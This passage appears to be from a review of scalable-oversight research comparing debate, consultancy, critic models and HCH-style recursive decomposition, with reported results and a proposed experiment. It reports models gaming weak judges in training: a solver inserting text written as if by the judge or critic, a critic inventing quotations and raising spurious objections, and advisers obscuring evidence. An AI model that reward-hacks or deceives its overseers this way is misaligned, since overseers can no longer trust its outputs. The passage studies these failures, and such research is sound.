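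Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a short story, and the judge answered questions about it after seeing only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many errors under consultancy occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had earlier found no benefit from debates of only one or two turns about the same kind of story.

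In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated such stories. Weaker models answered 48 percent of the questions correctly without help and 76 percent after a debate, while people went from 60 to 88 percent. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone adviser did. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this comparison was a little unfair to the lone-adviser setup, because the AI judge believed the adviser about 90 percent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge, and again more skilled models led to more accurate verdicts only in debate.

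In all these trials, the judge lacked only information. Anyone who could read the story could have answered the questions, so a debater could supply what the judge needed by quoting the decisive sentence. The proofs about debate concern a judge who can see the whole question but still can't work out the answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others, 2024) included mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

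### When the judge can read the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines when debate helps a judge of this kind. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model also plays a critic, who reads the solution and argues that it is correct or incorrect. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline omits the critic. This baseline is harder to beat than one in which an adviser is assigned an answer, because no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong.

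The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct and on incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
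|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two gains below 2 points are within the noise. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt. A second adviser on the proposer's side didn't close the gap, so the improvement on code came from the critic's independence and not just from extra text.

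The difference in ability between debaters and judge doesn't explain which pairs benefited. In the three pairs that did, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was without help, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The gpt-oss judge also checked less when it had a critic. It did its own derivation in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when it worked alone, but in only 16 to 31 percent with a critic, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports gains for the same three pairs on mathematics problems.

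Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, as we would expect if the critic supplies defeaters. But the whole gain came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged and added no measurable gain, even though debate's equivalence with deep recursion depends on having many turns.

### Opponents or colleagues

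Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* whether the two AIs should oppose each other. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question and exactly one answer was right. In the debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, which they call disagreement resolution, the models looked for the premise they disagreed about and could change their answers. In a third version, each model wrote its arguments without seeing the other's. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

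| Who decides, and with what help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two strong models alone | 64.6% |

The judges' accuracy rose from 19.6 to 49.2 percent. One of the two defended answers was always correct, so a judge choosing between them at random would have been right 50 percent of the time. The debates narrowed these judges' options to two answers but, on average, did not help them tell which was correct.

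The cooperative version did better in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, models and judge. The judge had little effect on this result, because the two models ended in agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. So the 62.1 percent mostly measures how often the two models agreed on the right answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on the wrong answer in roughly two cases out of five, and neither then argued against it.

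Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. HCH relies on a similar assumption about its copies. But the result doesn't favour HCH over debate, because nobody in this experiment splits the question into parts and the models aren't copies of the judge. The result suggests that opposition doesn't help a judge who can't follow the arguments. For one pair of models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but fell about 3 points behind with stronger ones.

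This result need not conflict with the gains from a critic on code and puzzles, because the critic there was free to agree with a correct solution, whereas Jiang and colleagues made one model defend a wrong answer every time. Their judges were also weak, and the weakest judge in the other study, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from a critic either.

### People as judges

In Carro and colleagues' trials with 507 people, the judges lacked expertise. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject.

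Before the debate, 41.3 percent of the judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6 percent did. With a single adviser, whom the judge could question, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement under debate was statistically significant, but part of it may have come from the low starting point, since guessing again at random would have raised accuracy to about 50 percent. With around a hundred people in each group, 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Some judges also answered a question about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, and their accuracy of 58.4 percent was also not clearly above chance.

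Combining judges helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve the results further. Among the judges in the single-subject debates and discussion groups, 61.3 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

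The same debates had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Using a model as a stand-in for a human judge is therefore risky, though most recent experiments do so.

### What happens as debaters get better at winning

The verdict of an ideal debate assumes optimal play, so the comparison with HCH depends more on whether judges become more accurate as the debaters get better at winning than on the accuracy of any one debate. If judges do become more accurate, we have some reason to trust the verdict under optimal play.

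Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* approximates optimal play by sampling statements and computing the alternating maximum and minimum from the verdict's definition over that sample. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge scored every line of play. The researchers could then vary how carefully either side chose its statements. The procedure took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per problem, so the main experiment had only 28 problems.

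When the proposer chose the solutions that the judge liked best, the judge approved more solutions to programming problems, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where the model also gained more from extra time to think than from a debate of the same length.

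Selecting among samples can't produce arguments the model would never have written. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on debates about mathematics problems. Alice solved the problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker, fixed judge decided who won. In the baseline, the judge rewarded Alice's solutions without seeing any criticism from Bob.

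Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent in the baseline and 74.7 percent with debate. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and that result. The difference was larger after the peak, because Alice learned to fool the judge in the baseline and her accuracy fell, while with debate it stayed close to its peak. By 30 percent of the way through baseline training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or Bob.

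But this result depended on a limit on how much Bob could write. Without one, his critiques grew until he won almost every debate, because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words or fewer, and they expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Giving Alice an extra turn to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Longer debates may therefore help in training, even though rebuttals changed few verdicts in the tests with fixed models.

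In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. He learned this only slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Wells and others, whom Kenton and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in their own training runs, where solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Such training benefits a user who takes only Alice's opening answer, but may not benefit one who relies on the judge's verdict.

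There is much less evidence about the newer protocols. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading questions and found that the models learned to exploit weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information. Both models had only a billion parameters, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so this is weak evidence about the protocol with more capable players.

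### Splitting questions into parts

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program took the human's place and split each task into subquestions. The model learned to solve the tasks without seeing correct answers, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on them. This showed that a model can learn from its own answers to subquestions without its errors growing uncontrollably. The experiment didn't test whether people can find good subquestions, because the researchers had written the rule for splitting each task.

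In 2020, Ought ran an experiment in which each participant saw only one step of an argument and judged it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the participants could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is discouraging for both HCH and debate, because they need people to judge a small claim correctly without seeing its full context.

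The largest early trial was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. A model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. The people who trained it could judge each step without reading the whole novel. Readers who knew the books rated about 5 percent of the results as highly as a typical human summary. The method can lose a theme that emerges only across many chapters if no step contains enough of the book to reveal it. It also split every book in the same way, so nobody had to work out how to divide the task.

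Ought had to pass each step to a different person, but a language model can now call copies of itself. In the method defined by *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes a subquestion and pauses while a new copy works on it. The new copy sees only that subquestion and can call further copies. When it finishes, its answer goes back to the model that called it, and its working is discarded. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design. This is nearly weak HCH, except that the copies do not imitate a human. As with HCH, the definition works only if the calls eventually end.

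*Recursive Language Models* (2025) is closer to strong HCH. A long document is stored outside the model, and the model writes code to open parts of it and pass them to copies of itself, much as people in strong HCH use pointers. Under one set of instructions, a planner reads the full problem and lists the subquestions. Each copy then answers one subquestion without seeing the problem, and must use the answers to earlier subquestions exactly as given. If one of those answers is wrong, the copies that depend on it have no chance to notice the error.

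*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that this method still performed strongly with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) on OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Models that read the whole text at once got much worse as the text grew. This supports factored cognition where the difficulty is length. But some of these tasks are easy to split. To find which of two labels is more common in a long list, we can cut up the list, count the labels in each part and add the counts. As with the hidden stories in debate experiments, success shows that the method can overcome limited access to a text, but it is little evidence that the method can answer a question like Euclid's, where the hard part is thinking of the right step.

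*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, found that accuracy dropped when copies could call further copies, and some questions took more than 700 seconds. One model, asked to compare how often two labels occurred, spent over 12 minutes printing its working and never gave the answer in the required form. In other cases, copies recalled mathematical or physical constants from memory instead of searching the text. HCH is supposed to gain power from every extra level, so a loss at the second level is a bad sign. But these models mainly failed to follow instructions, so the results are better evidence about the models than about whether the questions could be split.

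All the copies in HCH share one person's blind spots, and Carro and colleagues tested a similar problem with panels of models. They gave some judges on each panel a false belief, showed the panel a debate, and then let the judges discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. In panels of different models with different personas, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. When a lone judge disagreed with two copies of the same model, it gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong one only 17.7 percent. The researchers planted the false beliefs, and the judges didn't split the question into parts as HCH does, but the result is consistent with the worry that copies of the same person or model are poor at correcting one another.

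### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives a judge the same questions both as a debate and as a tree of subquestions. Kenton and colleagues come closest, in a side experiment without Bob. They required Alice to write her solutions in short numbered steps, for the same judge and the same kind of problem. Her accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting distracted her from the mathematics. But she still wrote every step herself, instead of separate copies each answering one. Arcadia Alignment's list of next topics includes protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims.

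A direct comparison would start with one fixed person or model, H, who acts both as the judge in the debate and as everyone in the tree. A model is more practical because its copies are exact. The questions should be ones that H can't answer alone even with all the material in view, but whose answers the experimenters know. H would then face each question in four ways:

- alone, with as much total time as the other methods use;
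- as the judge of a debate between stronger models;
- as a tree of copies that choose their own subquestions;
- as a tree of copies that receive their subquestions from a stronger model.

Comparing the two trees would distinguish the strong version of factored cognition from the weak one. If H succeeds on some questions only when the stronger model supplies the subquestions, debate would have an advantage on those questions that does not come from the debaters opposing each other.

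The experimenters would also have to compare the answers question by question. Suppose debate and the tree are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions. They always agree if they fail on the same questions, but they agree only 60 percent of the time if they never fail on the same question. Nearly all the published studies report average accuracy, which is 80 percent in both cases and so doesn't measure agreement.

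Some disagreement would be noise, so the experimenters should run each method several times on every question. If two runs of the debate agree 90 percent of the time, then 88 percent agreement between debate and tree is barely lower than noise alone would produce. The experimenters could then strengthen the debaters and enlarge the tree in stages. If disagreement shrinks at every stage, that would suggest that the two ideals give the same answers to such questions. Persistent disagreement would suggest that they don't, provided that both methods are still becoming more accurate.

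These experiments require questions with known answers, but the two ideals are meant for questions without them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) ran debates on subjective questions, for which nobody can calculate the judge's accuracy. On such questions, an experiment could still measure how often debate and the tree disagree, but not which of them was right.
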